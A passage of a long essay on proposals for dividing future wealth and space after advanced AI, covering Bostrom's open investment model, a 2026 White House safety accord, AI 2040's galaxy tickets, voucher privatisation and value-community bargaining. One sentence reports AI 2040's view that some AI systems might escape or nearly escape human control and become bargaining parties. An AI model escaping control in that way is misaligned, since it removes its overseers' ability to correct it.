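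Forethought would also copy Intelsat's start as a temporary agreement among a few countries. Its founders needed only two years to get from the American law to a signed treaty, partly because they postponed the hardest questions. A few founding members of an AI project could have full access to the technology, and a larger group could join later with less access. American allies would have more bargaining power than in 1964, since the United States depends on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands to make advanced chips.

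Intelsat's promise to renegotiate is harder to copy for AI. The United States gave up some of its later influence in exchange for control over the early decisions, and it expected its lead to shrink in any case. With AI the lead might grow, and Forethought concedes that the United States might then be less willing to make the same trade.

### Shares for sale to everyone

Investors could join Intelsat only through their governments, except for Americans, who could buy Comsat's shares on the market. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes letting investors everywhere buy shares in the company or companies developing AGI. They could be private individuals, pension funds or foreign governments, even those of the host country's rivals. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them.

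Bostrom thinks the present situation roughly approximates Open Global Investment. Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, although a few people hold controlling stakes. Large institutions in friendly countries can probably negotiate stakes in the private AI companies, and almost any investor can buy shares in firms that have already invested in them. He mainly argues for moving further in this direction and against moving away from it, above all through nationalisation.

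In his most detailed example, a single American company issues three classes of share. Each share earns the same profit, but a Class A share carries 1 vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares. Only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could hold Class B or C, and Class C could go to founders and other key parties. He also suggests a limit on foreign ownership, perhaps 20% of the company for any one country. The numbers are illustrative, and he thinks both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread.

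The American government could still tax the company, vet its technical staff against espionage, ban unsafe products, and halt work on more advanced models until they met its standards. It would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it, or force foreigners to sell their shares. Other governments could vote their shares, regulate the company's products at home and, as a last resort, seize any data centres on their territory if the American government broke these promises.

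Bostrom intends the arrangement for the years before superintelligence, so it isn't a plan for dividing galaxies. But he expects it to shape the starting conditions for what follows. The owners of the leading company would enter any later negotiation with the best disagreement points of any private party.

### One percent of the profits, most of the votes

In a hypothetical company with a million shares, the founders hold 10,000 Class C shares, investors from countries inside the framework hold 50,000 Class B shares, and everyone else holds 940,000 Class A shares.

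| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 940,000 | 1 | 94% | 8.2% |
| B | 50,000 | 10 | 5% | 4.4% |
| C | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 87.4% |

The founders alone would decide whether the company paid out $100 billion, of which they would receive $1 billion. They could also sell most of their stake and keep control. If each Class C share became a Class A share when sold, fewer than 1,500 of the original 10,000 Class C shares, about 0.15% of the company, would be enough to outvote all the other owners.

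Suppose China bought up to the 20% limit. Outside the framework, it could hold only Class A shares, with a fifth of the profits and 1.7% of the votes. The value of this stake depends on what China wants. A fifth is far more than the 1% of future resources that would satisfy either government in Forethought's example of an even race. But a share of profits does not guarantee a share of resources if other people decide what the company does with its AI. The stake would also do little for a government that wants security or wants the future to reflect its ideology.

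The 20% ownership limit brings back the incentive to split. A government that has reached it can gain by buying more through a friendly fund in another country, so someone has to trace who really owns each share.

The same split between profits and votes could give many more people control of a company. Bostrom hopes that charities with a duty to benefit all of humanity would own a significant part of the company. If a trust held the Class C shares and every person on Earth could vote for its trustees, investors would receive 99% of the profits while everyone alive had an equal say in 87% of the votes. But founders would have little reason to agree to this, and the proposal relies on persuading the people who now hold power.

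### Bostrom's case against the alternatives

Some writers want the United States to develop AGI as a government programme, like the Manhattan Project. Bostrom points out that this would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership. He compares such a programme with share ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. If the 4.2% of people who are American held equal stakes and nobody else held any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. That is less equal than the current distribution of the world's wealth, at about 0.89, or of share ownership, which Bostrom estimates at 0.90 to 0.92.

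The comparison is fair for profits, with two reservations. Founders and early backers own much more of an AI company than of the stock market as a whole, so its coefficient would be higher. A single number also doesn't show who gains. A poor American would gain more from a national project, a rich Swiss investor would gain more from open shares, and a Nigerian farmer without savings would own nothing in either case. Bostrom adds that governments would tax the profits and spend some of them on people who own no shares.

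Bostrom also expects a company to spread power more widely than a secret programme would. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman learned of it after he became president. A company and its regulator could each stop a dangerous development, whereas only the government could stop one in its own laboratory. Rival countries would have more reason to race against a national project than against a company they partly owned. Bostrom admits that shares would not currently be enough to make China abandon its own efforts.

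Others have proposed an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Bostrom doubts that such a laboratory could keep secrets with staff from all over the world, or move as fast as a company. Governments would also have to pay for it, and it wouldn't stop anyone else from building AGI.

He is more sympathetic to an Intelsat for AI, which would already resemble a company, but prefers private owners. If politically influential families in many countries owned shares, he thinks they would resist any government that tried to seize the company. Multinationals take on prominent local partners in countries with weak courts for the same reason. He concedes that governments might see a joint project as more legitimate. They might also prefer it for tax reasons, since an American company pays most of its tax to the United States.

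His other argument is legal, and he has developed it since the first version of the proposal. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, but the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, including property owned by foreigners. He recalls that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue their atomic cooperation after the war, but that Congress cut Britain off with a law in 1946.

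Another of Bostrom's examples helps his case less. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux, and the United States took the land nine years later. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux more than $100 million under the same constitutional protection of property that Bostrom relies on. The protection eventually worked, but it took over a century and provided only money, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. Shareholders who lost a claim to part of the universe might also find that no payment could replace it.

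### People without savings

Bostrom acknowledges that each person in a poor country would have very little influence, and calls this unfortunate. But he argues that they would probably have even less under realistic alternatives such as a national project or a closely held company. Governments, religious organisations and charities could also buy shares for people who can't afford them.

Buying in would cost some countries far more than others relative to their output. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion, and Nigeria and the United States each want a stake equal to their share of the world's population. Nigeria would have to pay about $29 billion, roughly a tenth of its annual output, while the United States would pay $42 billion, or about 0.14% of its own. The price would also rise as investors became more confident about AI, so a country that had to save up first would probably have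 to pay more.

Bostrom has another answer for the case in which AI makes its owners astronomically rich. If one person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everybody alive could have about ten solar systems. The arithmetic is right, and it is reasonable to hope for one moderately generous owner. But the recipients would depend on a donor and have no say over the other 99.9%. Bostrom also notes that nobody knows how today's philanthropists would behave after such a change, and that many people care about their position relative to others, which no gift of this size would improve.

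Many people who do own shares leave the voting to someone else. Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom compares them to elected representatives, though savers usually choose a fund for its fees rather than for how it votes. An AI delegate could tell the fund how to vote each saver's portion of the shares. Teresa, the Portuguese nurse, would then have a say through her pension, but her neighbour, who has no savings, would not. In the invented company, delegates acting together for every Class A shareholder would still control only 8% of the votes.

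### Early owners keep their lead

Opening a company to new investors doesn't reduce the advantage of those who came first. Someone who bought 1% of a company when it was worth $1 billion paid $10 million. At $1 trillion, the same 1% costs $10 billion. New buyers pay the market price, so they gain only if AI turns out to be worth more than the market already expects. By then, most of the gain from the early years has gone to the founders, employees and first backers.

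Some critics object to early investors keeping their gains because they think these investors endangered everyone by starting a race to build AI. Bostrom replies that the investors followed the rules of the time, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating what they earned. He says governments could still tax very large gains more heavily, for example by an extra 10 percentage points on gains above $1 trillion or above 1% of GDP. Rates close to 100% would amount to seizure and would end the Open Global Investment model.

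His answer allows for considerable redistribution, but the tax would go to the country that collected it. An American tax on an American founder would move money from one rich person to a government that represents 4.2% of humanity, and the money would reach other countries only through foreign aid or a treaty.

### Governments can override a company

The American government can already compel firms to give its military orders priority, block foreign purchases of sensitive companies, and restrict the information that foreign shareholders receive. Bostrom thinks an AI company would be easier to seize than an arms manufacturer, because it would have enormous profits and few employees to defend it, and because voters might blame it for the loss of their jobs.

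Besides recruiting influential shareholders, he suggests placing data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments keys needed to keep the American ones running. If nine countries each held a key and the machines needed signals from at least four, stopping the company would take at least six countries withholding theirs. This would give foreign investors a threat that doesn't depend on American courts. It would also bring states back as equal parties, since each key would count the same regardless of its holder's shares.

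A company that the United States cannot easily seize may also be hard for it to shut down. That would be a safety problem, because Bostrom's scheme relies on the host government being able to stop dangerous work. Data centres abroad would make stopping such work harder unless the other host countries enforced the same rules.

Critics also doubt that Donald Trump's government could make a promise that foreigners would believe. Bostrom replied in 2025 that investors still wanted American assets and that yields on US 30-year bonds were not high by historical standards. That shows confidence that the US will pay its debts, but it is weaker evidence that the US would let Chinese shareholders profit from a technology that could decide a war.

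### Six companies at the White House

Companies have begun to sign political agreements in their own names. On 29 September 2026, Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI.

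In the one-page document, each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, stop them from breaking into computer systems, and set up an internal team to check whether these controls work. Each also agreed to hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator and have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole process. The companies committed to these measures whether or not a law later requires them.

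*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it adds no legal requirements, so no court can hold the companies to it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

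The White House has since announced dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then too. The December announcement lists SpaceX where the September reports listed xAI, another of Musk's companies.

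The accord covers safety and doesn't commit anybody to share profits or resources. It is still a precedent for treating companies as parties, because a government that could have proposed a law to regulate them signed a joint commitment with them instead. Each company had one signature, whatever its size. Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developers did not sign, and the six companies' shareholders had no vote on it.

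Other groups have a lesser role. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it has 120 days to report and will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. The companies could have refused to sign the accord, but the other groups can withhold only their advice.

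### Saving up for a galaxy

Lermen counts Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness, among the people who believe AI shares will one day buy galaxies. Aschenbrenner has apparently believed this for years. Landymore (2026), in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that he had long told people at dinner parties he was saving money to buy galaxies.

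This is evidence that someone with a great deal of money took the idea seriously, but it doesn't make the idea more likely to be true, since he wasn't selling galaxies and couldn't enforce ownership of one. An investor can also put money into AI for ordinary reasons, so rising share prices don't show that the market expects anyone to own the stars. Calculations that convert each dollar of present wealth into stars assume that today's fortunes last until the division, and Aschenbrenner's did badly within a few years. His fund had borrowed to buy AI shares, and by the end of July 2026 it had lost more than two thirds of its value. Investors who had to sell their AI shares during that fall would have no claim on the companies, even if AI later made the remaining shareholders as rich as he had predicted.

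## A share for every person: the AI 2040 space plan and its critics

People without savings get nothing when shareholders are the parties, but they would get a share if every living person received an equal claim to space. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommendation rather than a forecast, published in July 2026, includes a plan along these lines. The plan appears in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance, separate from the proposed treaty between the United States and China. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that the team worried that discussing which kind of auction should allocate galaxies would put off officials in Washington.

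### Tickets that people can sell

In the scenario, the division happens after 2040, once people have built a superintelligence they trust. Alexander writes that the superintelligences would help chart humanity's expansion in consultation with governments, and readers of the plan refer to delegates negotiating a treaty with AI assistants beside them. Individuals therefore seem to receive shares without bargaining for them.

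Readers describe the shares as tickets, each worth on average about a ten-billionth of everything within reach. Holders may sell them for assets on Earth, though the supplement suggests a waiting period first, which even it calls somewhat paternalistic. It also raises the possibility of releasing a tenth of the resources now, another tenth in a century, another in a millennium, and so on. The epilogue mentions giving 10% to people who behaved altruistically. Universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, would apply everywhere.

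Alexander does not describe the rules of the auctions, but they matter. In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island by auction, each starting with the same number of clamshells. The auction ends when nobody would prefer someone else's purchases to their own. Suppose Teresa, the Portuguese nurse, and her neighbour each have 100 clamshells to spend on ten galaxies, one much closer than the others. Teresa spends everything on the near one. Her neighbour, who wants as many as possible, buys the other nine for about 11 clamshells each. Neither envies the other. If they bid with money instead, the neighbour, who has no savings, gets nothing. An auction with equal budgets can therefore let people with equal claims choose the galaxies they care about, but an auction for money can undo that equality completely.

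The supplement briefly suggests that AI guards on every probe, which it calls nightwatchmen, could enforce people's claims. In Forethought's fuller version, the guard would keep a decisive military advantage over its colony, watch for attempts to build rival AIs, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It might also collect taxes for shared purposes such as defence or research. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, all the guards would adopt it when the news reached them. The guards could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried galaxies out of contact.

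Identical guards might all share the same flaw, but designing each one differently would raise the chance that at least one was bad. Forethought says it would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow code. Without such guarantees, a sold galaxy would be worth very little, since the buyer would have to rely on the guard for millions of years.

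### Why a critic expects the rich to end up with the galaxies

One critic on the forum LessWrong would gladly take the future that AI 2040 describes over at least 95% of the alternatives, but objects to how it ends. In the epilogue, wealthy people buy up other people's galaxies, so the distribution of wealth just before advanced AI permanently determines how the universe is divided. Everyone else is rich by today's standards but can never catch up.

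The critic thinks the stakes are lifespans rather than luxuries. A mind would need energy to keep running, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so the owner of one galaxy would die about a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand. But if a mind ran on 100 watts, roughly what a human body uses, and somebody could store the light of 100 billion stars like the Sun, one galaxy would keep it running for more than 10⁴⁵ years. Whether the owner of one galaxy has a complaint depends on whether the next 10⁴⁸ years are worth as much as the first 10⁴⁵, and many people would not know how to answer that.

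The argument about incentives does not depend on that. People who expect to keep whatever they hold when AI arrives have a reason to acquire as much as possible beforehand, and to fight safety measures that might delay their gains. The supplement raises a similar concern, that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the crucial years trying to improve their bargaining position.

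Equal claims would come to mirror present wealth only if poorer people sold most of theirs. The 82% of people with less than $100,000 own about 13% of the world's household wealth, but an equal division would give them 82% of the galaxies. To fall to 13%, they would have to sell about five sixths of their share, or nearly 14 billion galaxies if 20 billion are within reach. Whether they would sell that much depends on the price, which a few people have tried to guess.

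One online estimate divides the world's wealth, about $500 trillion, by 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way, which gives a price of $25,000 each. Counting only the assets that people can readily invest gives $13,000. Both figures are ceilings, because nobody will spend everything on galaxies. The estimate's floor is about 1% of world assets, or $250 per galaxy. If galaxies sold for less, whoever was in power a thousand years later would probably declare the sale unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the owners' probes.

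Buying 14 billion galaxies at $25,000 each would cost about $350 trillion, or 70% of the world's wealth, which the buyers could not raise. At $250 each, the galaxies would cost $3.5 trillion, which the rich could easily afford. So equal claims would end up distributed like present wealth only if most people sold theirs very cheaply. One reader of the plan doubts that they would, because there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell.

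Someone who sold a full share of 2.5 galaxies would receive $62,500 at the highest price, $32,500 at the middle one and $625 at the lowest. These figures assume a cash sale at today's level of wealth, with every galaxy worth the same. The "citizen's dividend" in AI 2040 reaches $1.6 million per person per year in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. At that rate, the highest price equals about two weeks' income and the lowest less than four hours'. Someone who sold before the boom and kept the cash would have made a terrible deal, but someone who invested it in AI companies might have done much better.

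In the scenario, though, the dividend begins in 2033 and space is divided after 2040, so most people who received the dividend would have no urgent need to sell their claims by then. People in countries without a dividend would still urgently need to sell, as would people everywhere if governments handed out claims now.

### Russia's vouchers

Russians sold equal claims on state companies under pressure in the 1990s. From October 1992 the government offered each of about 148 million citizens, including children, a voucher for a fee of 25 roubles. Officials based its face value of 10,000 roubles, about $40 at the time, on the book value of state companies before prices rose about 26-fold in a single year. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the programme, said a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars.

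Holders could exchange their vouchers for company shares at auction, hand them to an investment fund or sell them. Vouchers sold on the street for about $4 to $20. Funds collected more than 40 million vouchers, and many of the funds later failed or disappeared. The economists Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who had advised the government, calculated that the auction prices implied a total value of less than $12 billion for all of Russian industry. At its auction price, the gas company Gazprom was worth about $250 million. By 1997 its stock market value was about $40 billion, 160 times as much.

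The vouchers were cheap partly because people needed money for food and partly because buyers did not know whether managers would ever pay a dividend or whether the next government would cancel the sales. Claims on galaxies would also be cheap if people doubted the treaty, and the few who trusted it, or had helped to write it, could buy from those who didn't.

The critic of AI 2040 fairly presents the vouchers as a precedent for equal claims that people can sell freely, but sales by citizens were only part of what happened. Workers and managers could buy a majority of most companies on special terms, so the vouchers covered only a minority of the shares. In 1995 the government also borrowed from a few banks, pledging its remaining stakes as security. It never repaid the loans, and the banks kept control of 38% of Norilsk Nickel for about $170 million and 45% of the oil company Yukos for about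 $159 million. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented any of this. To stop galaxies from ending up with insiders, a treaty would also have to control what happens to the resources it doesn't distribute.

### Shares that nobody may sell

The critic's main remedy is to make the shares inalienable, so that people may use them but not sell them, pledge them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. The law already restricts some transactions in this way. Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits, most countries ban the sale of organs, and nobody can sell themselves into slavery. The critic adds that redistributing wealth may be politically impossible, whereas a ban on sales takes nothing from anyone.

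Alaska has had a system like this for more than fifty years. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by giving 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new Native corporations. Every Native person alive on 18 December 1971 could enrol and receive 100 shares, which they could not sell. The ban on sales was due to end in 1991, and many shareholders feared that outsiders would then buy up the land. In 1987 Congress therefore extended the ban until a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it, and the regional corporations have all kept it. Keeping ownership in Native hands did not guarantee that the shares would be worth much. Several corporations lost heavily in their early business ventures, and one of the regional corporations filed for bankruptcy in 1986.

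A ban also prevents exchanges that both sides want. In Forethought's example, Ava could not have made her ninefold gain if she had been barred from trading her share. Someone who cares only about the next eighty years has no use for a galaxy a billion light-years away, and could trade it to someone who would give a great deal to fill it with flourishing lives. A parent in a poor country might prefer a child's medical treatment to a share of any size.

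The critic replies that nearly everyone would find some use for their share, even if they only mined it and sent the output home. Sending output home won't work for most of the reachable universe. A shipment from a galaxy a billion light-years away would arrive more than two billion years after the probe set out, and one from the most distant reachable galaxies would never arrive, because space is expanding too fast for it to make the return trip.

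Buyers could also try to get around a ban. American law forbids retired soldiers to sign over their pensions, but finance companies have offered them lump sums in return for years of pension payments and avoided calling the deal a transfer. The holder of a galaxy could similarly promise to follow a buyer's instructions about it, or appoint the buyer as manager for life. Either arrangement would leave the holder with a title few people would care about, because the buyer would make every decision.

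Such evasion might be easier to stop in space than on Earth. A buyer who pays now for control of a distant galaxy needs something to enforce the agreement when the probes arrive, because the seller may have changed their mind by then. If the nightwatchmen refused to enforce these contracts, buyers would have little reason to pay. The nightwatchmen could still enforce swaps of one galaxy for another, which would allow Ava some of her trades without letting anyone sell their share for cash. The ban would fail where the buyer didn't need enforcement, for instance because the seller's descendants or AI would keep the promise voluntarily.

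One reply to this kind of worry is that it would be fine for a billionaire's heirs to own galaxies so long as everybody else could safely enjoy the equivalent of $10 million a year. Another reader thinks the poor would not be safe, because people who own enough property use the power it gives them to take the rest, sometimes by getting laws passed in their favor. On that view, a ban on selling the shares would not be enough, because the owners of everything else could get it repealed.

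### Leaving most of it for later

The critic also proposes allocating only a little at first, so that later generations can correct mistakes. People would divide everything within 1,000 light-years now, and some future competition or civic process would assign each further 1,000-light-year-thick shell in turn.

The first shell, extending 1,000 light-years from the Sun, would contain only about ten million stars, or one for every 800 people. Probes cannot travel faster than light, so they would take at least 1,000 years to cross each shell, leaving time to assign the next one before they reached it. Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away, would be assigned in about the 2,500th round. This approach would deliberately leave almost everything undecided at first, but it would do little to satisfy people who want a firm promise of a large share before they agree to cooperate.

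The supplement's schedule moves much faster at the beginning. If each round after the first century came ten times later than the one before, the last tenth would be due in ten billion years. On Ord's figures, a fifth of the reachable galaxies would be out of reach after one billion years. Somebody would therefore have to send probes long before anyone owned the destinations, and the guards on board would have to look after galaxies that had no owners yet. Whoever controlled those guards would be in a strong position to keep the galaxies.

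The critic admits that later rounds may not be fair either. People who did well in the first round could use what they won to make themselves cleverer and better prepared for the next. But organisers could correct the rules between rounds, which would be impossible with a single, final division.

For the same reason, the critic dislikes the reward for altruists, which would be a one-off prize. If 1% of people qualified for the 10%, each would get ten times an equal share of the whole universe on top of their ordinary share. With a prize that large, nobody could tell altruism from a good imitation of it. A judge who could look at what people did before they heard of the prize would do better, but publishing the plan has already made that harder.

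The Sun could be divided before the galaxies. It gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so an equal share for each of eight billion people would be more than 2,000 times the power that all of humanity uses now. People could use their shares within their own lifetimes, and they would have a much better idea of what a share was worth before selling it. Light crosses the planetary system in hours, so ordinary courts and police could enforce the division without an AI guard on every probe. Whoever held most of the Sun's output could launch the most probes, so an equal division of the galaxies would mean less if a few companies had already taken the Sun.

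### Who is on the list

In June 1494, 15 months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Spain and Portugal agreed in the Treaty of Tordesillas on a line dividing the lands outside Christian rule between them, although they had no maps of the Americas and Columbus thought he had reached Asia. *Carving up the future* uses the treaty to show how quickly powerful parties can make enormous decisions, and advises readers not to settle for less than three galaxies each. Dividing 20 billion galaxies equally among eight billion people would give each person only 2.5. The people who lived in the Americas were not parties to the treaty, and a plan to give every person a share also has to specify who is included.

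The simplest list contains everyone alive on a certain date. It is hard to manipulate, but it leaves out anyone born later. Alaska Native corporations had this problem, since Native children born after 18 December 1971 could get shares only by inheritance or as a gift from a relative. Several corporations have since voted to issue new shares to them, which reduced each original shareholder's portion.

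Inheritance would provide for later generations for a while, but if the population doubled every generation, each person's inheritance would halve each time. An equal share of 2.5 galaxies contains about 250 billion stars, so after 38 generations, or about a thousand years, the average descendant would have less than one star. By then, no probe would have travelled beyond the first of the critic's shells.

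If each later round instead counted whoever was alive at the time, large families would gain. Suppose 1% of the world's people belong to a group that grows by 3% a year, while the rest of the population stays the same size. After a century the group would be about 16% of humanity and receive about 16% of that round. This could happen without anyone planning it, but once people knew the rule, some would plan it. Parents who wanted influence could raise children, or have AI raise them, to be loyal above all.

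Digital minds could do the same much faster. If a mind and all its copies could each copy themselves once a day, they would outnumber all living humans after 33 days, provided there were enough computers to run them. With equal shares per head, they would then own more than half of whatever remained to be divided.

When a LessWrong reader raised cloning as an objection to later rounds, the critic proposed counting all the clones of a person as one. This works at first, but after five hundred years apart two copies might have different friends, beliefs and projects, and it would be strange to still count them as one person. Somebody could also get around the rule by altering each copy slightly, or by designing new minds that shared all the designer's aims. The critic thinks the plan's universal rights might forbid making people who are forced to agree with their maker. But all parents shape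 their children, so the guards would have to decide how much shaping to allow.

Another rule would require anyone who creates a person, whether a baby or a copy, to provide for them out of their own share. Creating people would then move shares around without increasing their total, so the incentive to multiply would disappear, just as creditors gain nothing by splitting their claims under the proportional rule. But a child's share would depend on the parents' choices. A child with seven siblings would get much less than an only child, and a person whose parents had sold everything would get nothing. The rule would also let a holder get around a ban on sales by "adopting" a buyer.

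AI systems that are not copies of any human are harder still to count. If a company runs a million instances of one model at once, counting instances would give the model a million shares, counting models would give it one, and counting computers would favour whoever bought the most. AI 2040 gives a different reason to deal with AIs. Alexander writes that if some of them escape or nearly escape, people should be ready to trade with them instead of treating them only as enemies. Those AIs would become parties because of the damage they could do, whether or not anybody counted them as persons.

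### Counting everyone without handing out shares

A plan can also take every living person into account without giving each one a share. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, proposed that the first superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where those improved wishes agreed. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, and the system would need more agreement to act than to hold back.

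*Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* notes that Yudkowsky's proposal starts from all living humans. He chose this because he thought a few programmers had no right to take control of everyone else's future, and that a system based on the programmers' moral views would lock in their mistakes. He also wanted humanity to stay in charge of its future and have room for moral growth, since people in every past century held beliefs that their descendants find appalling.

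He also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the first AI. If it served whoever built it, every group would want to build it first or attack those who were ahead, but a group would gain much less by being first if the AI counted everyone in the same way. Nick Bostrom later illustrated this with the Afghan Taliban and the Swedish Humanist Association. Each believes that people who knew more would adopt its view, so both could accept the same procedure and expect it to favour them.

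Yudkowsky has a similar answer for animals, the dead and people not yet born. Programmers do not have to list them, because the system will count them if humanity, on reflection, wants them to count. This answer is weak because it makes their interests depend on other people's sympathy, which a share of one's own is supposed to avoid. Programmers could also use the same argument to justify leaving out most humans. One writer in the same discussion predicts that starting from only his own brain would give the same final answers, because he would soon have all he could use for himself and would want everybody else's wishes to count. He may be right about himself, but everyone else would have to trust him on that.

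There are no shares to sell, so present wealth does not buy influence, and because the list includes only living humans, nobody has a reason to multiply. But while Teresa could check whether she had received a galaxy, she could not check whether an AI had correctly worked out what she would want after a thousand years of thought. Even if it had, she might not recognise herself in the result.

Some readers asked why AI 2040 did not let superintelligence settle the moral questions before anyone signed a treaty over space. One of the plan's writers answered that in practice people probably should leave most of these questions to AI, if it is wise enough, but that the team wanted to show concretely what the answer might look like. Another participant thought the plan needed a rule that an ordinary intelligent person could read in one paragraph and accept as fair, and nobody had yet written that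 paragraph for Yudkowsky's proposal.

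## Value communities: Lebanon's sectarian seats and the moral parliament

Giving every person an equal share ignores what people want to do with it. Suppose two communities of the same size want different things. The Gardeners care only about the nearest 1% of reachable resources, where they want to live and look after their holy places. The Settlers value all reachable resources equally. If each community gets half of the near resources and half of the far ones, each gets half of what it wants. If the Gardeners take the nearest 1% and the Settlers take the rest, the Gardeners get everything they want and the Settlers get 99%.

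Governments could easily miss this division. If every country contains as many Gardeners as Settlers, no government has a reason to ask for near resources rather than far ones, and a treaty may split both kinds among the countries. People who held personal shares could reach it by trading them, if the rules allowed it. But some aims, such as keeping a galaxy wild, need many people to contribute, and each would rather leave the contributing to others. A community that negotiates as one party can contribute on behalf of all its members.

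The Gardeners do well even if they are weak. If neither side can secure anything without a deal, Nash's formula gives the Gardeners their whole 1% unless the Settlers have more than 99 times their bargaining weight. A market leads to the same threshold. Gardeners who owned only 1% of everything could trade all their distant holdings, 0.99% of the total, for the equal amount they lacked nearby, and the Settlers would lose nothing.

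### When values can trade

Tomasik describes bargaining between values as a market of this kind. In his example, one faction wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs planets that contain iron, while another wants to run flourishing simulated minds and needs stars for energy, so each gives up what the other needs. Trade also makes being weaker less of a disadvantage. Nils, the deep ecologist, and Ruth, who wants to end wild animals' suffering, can choose from a curve of possible compromises. In Tomasik's illustration, Nils's score is 100 minus a hundredth of the square of Ruth's. If Nils has an 80% chance of winning the race, the Nash division gives him about 89 and her about 33, instead of the 80 and 20 they could expect without a compromise.

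In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine a majority who would be satisfied if the Milky Way became a utopia that matched common-sense morality, and a minority of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible in the universe as a whole. If the minority took every other reachable galaxy, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, because the majority hardly cares about those galaxies. Groups can also trade when they want different kinds of star system or differ in patience or tolerance for risk. Sometimes one use of resources can serve two views at once. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a society whose members had both.

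These gains mostly disappear when both sides value every unit of resources equally, wherever and whenever it becomes available, but want to use it differently. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who agree that worship matters but worship different gods. They have little to offer each other, but either could make a good deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Dividing the future among value communities may therefore help least when the communities are very similar.

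The timing of a bargain also matters because people's wants may change. Most people's wants are modest today, so a bargain struck now could satisfy them with few resources. Once nearby resources have met those wants, people may begin to value each additional galaxy as much as the last. If the Gardeners' descendants changed in this way, their ancestors would have signed away 99% of what the descendants wanted, and the Settlers would have good reason to enforce the deal.

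*Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, extends the same idea by dividing the cosmos into shells around the Earth. The innermost shells go to what the essay calls mundane values, such as raising children and partying at the weekend, and the outermost go to exotic ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. A footnote illustrates this with two sets of values, each of which places a hundred times as much weight on its own kind of resource as on the other. Splitting both resources equally gives each set a score of 50.5, while allocating each set its favoured resource gives each 100. The Nash solution is the second division.

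The essay nevertheless puts the chance of such an outcome at only about 5%, the product of four guesses: 75% that resources go to whichever values give them the most weight, 50% that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence, 45% that the two still favour different things by then, and 30% that the arrangement lasts. The essay acknowledges that the multiplication is less exact than it looks, but a low chance of lasting seems right for a plan that has to hold for billions of years.

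A reader objected that some people's ideal worlds are nightmares to others. For example, someone who thinks wild nature is full of suffering can't easily share a planet with someone who thinks a fully managed environment is torture. The author replied that people who worry about wild suffering usually care about suffering everywhere, so they would accept distant resources instead. That may be true of Ruth, but the author concedes a harder case. Some Jews would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple in Jerusalem, and Muslims would mourn if anyone destroyed the al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. Both groups want the same hill, and distant resources can't replace it. Tomasik notes that offering money for something sacred tends to make people less willing to compromise, although they may give up one sacred thing for another.

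Communities that announce what they care about also become easier to threaten. In one of Forethought's examples, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat large numbers of them. A government that wants more galaxies is harder to blackmail in this way, because the threatener would usually lose something similar by carrying out the threat. Forethought thinks that, on many moral views, carrying out even a small proportion of such threats could cancel most of the value that trade creates.

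### A parliament inside one head

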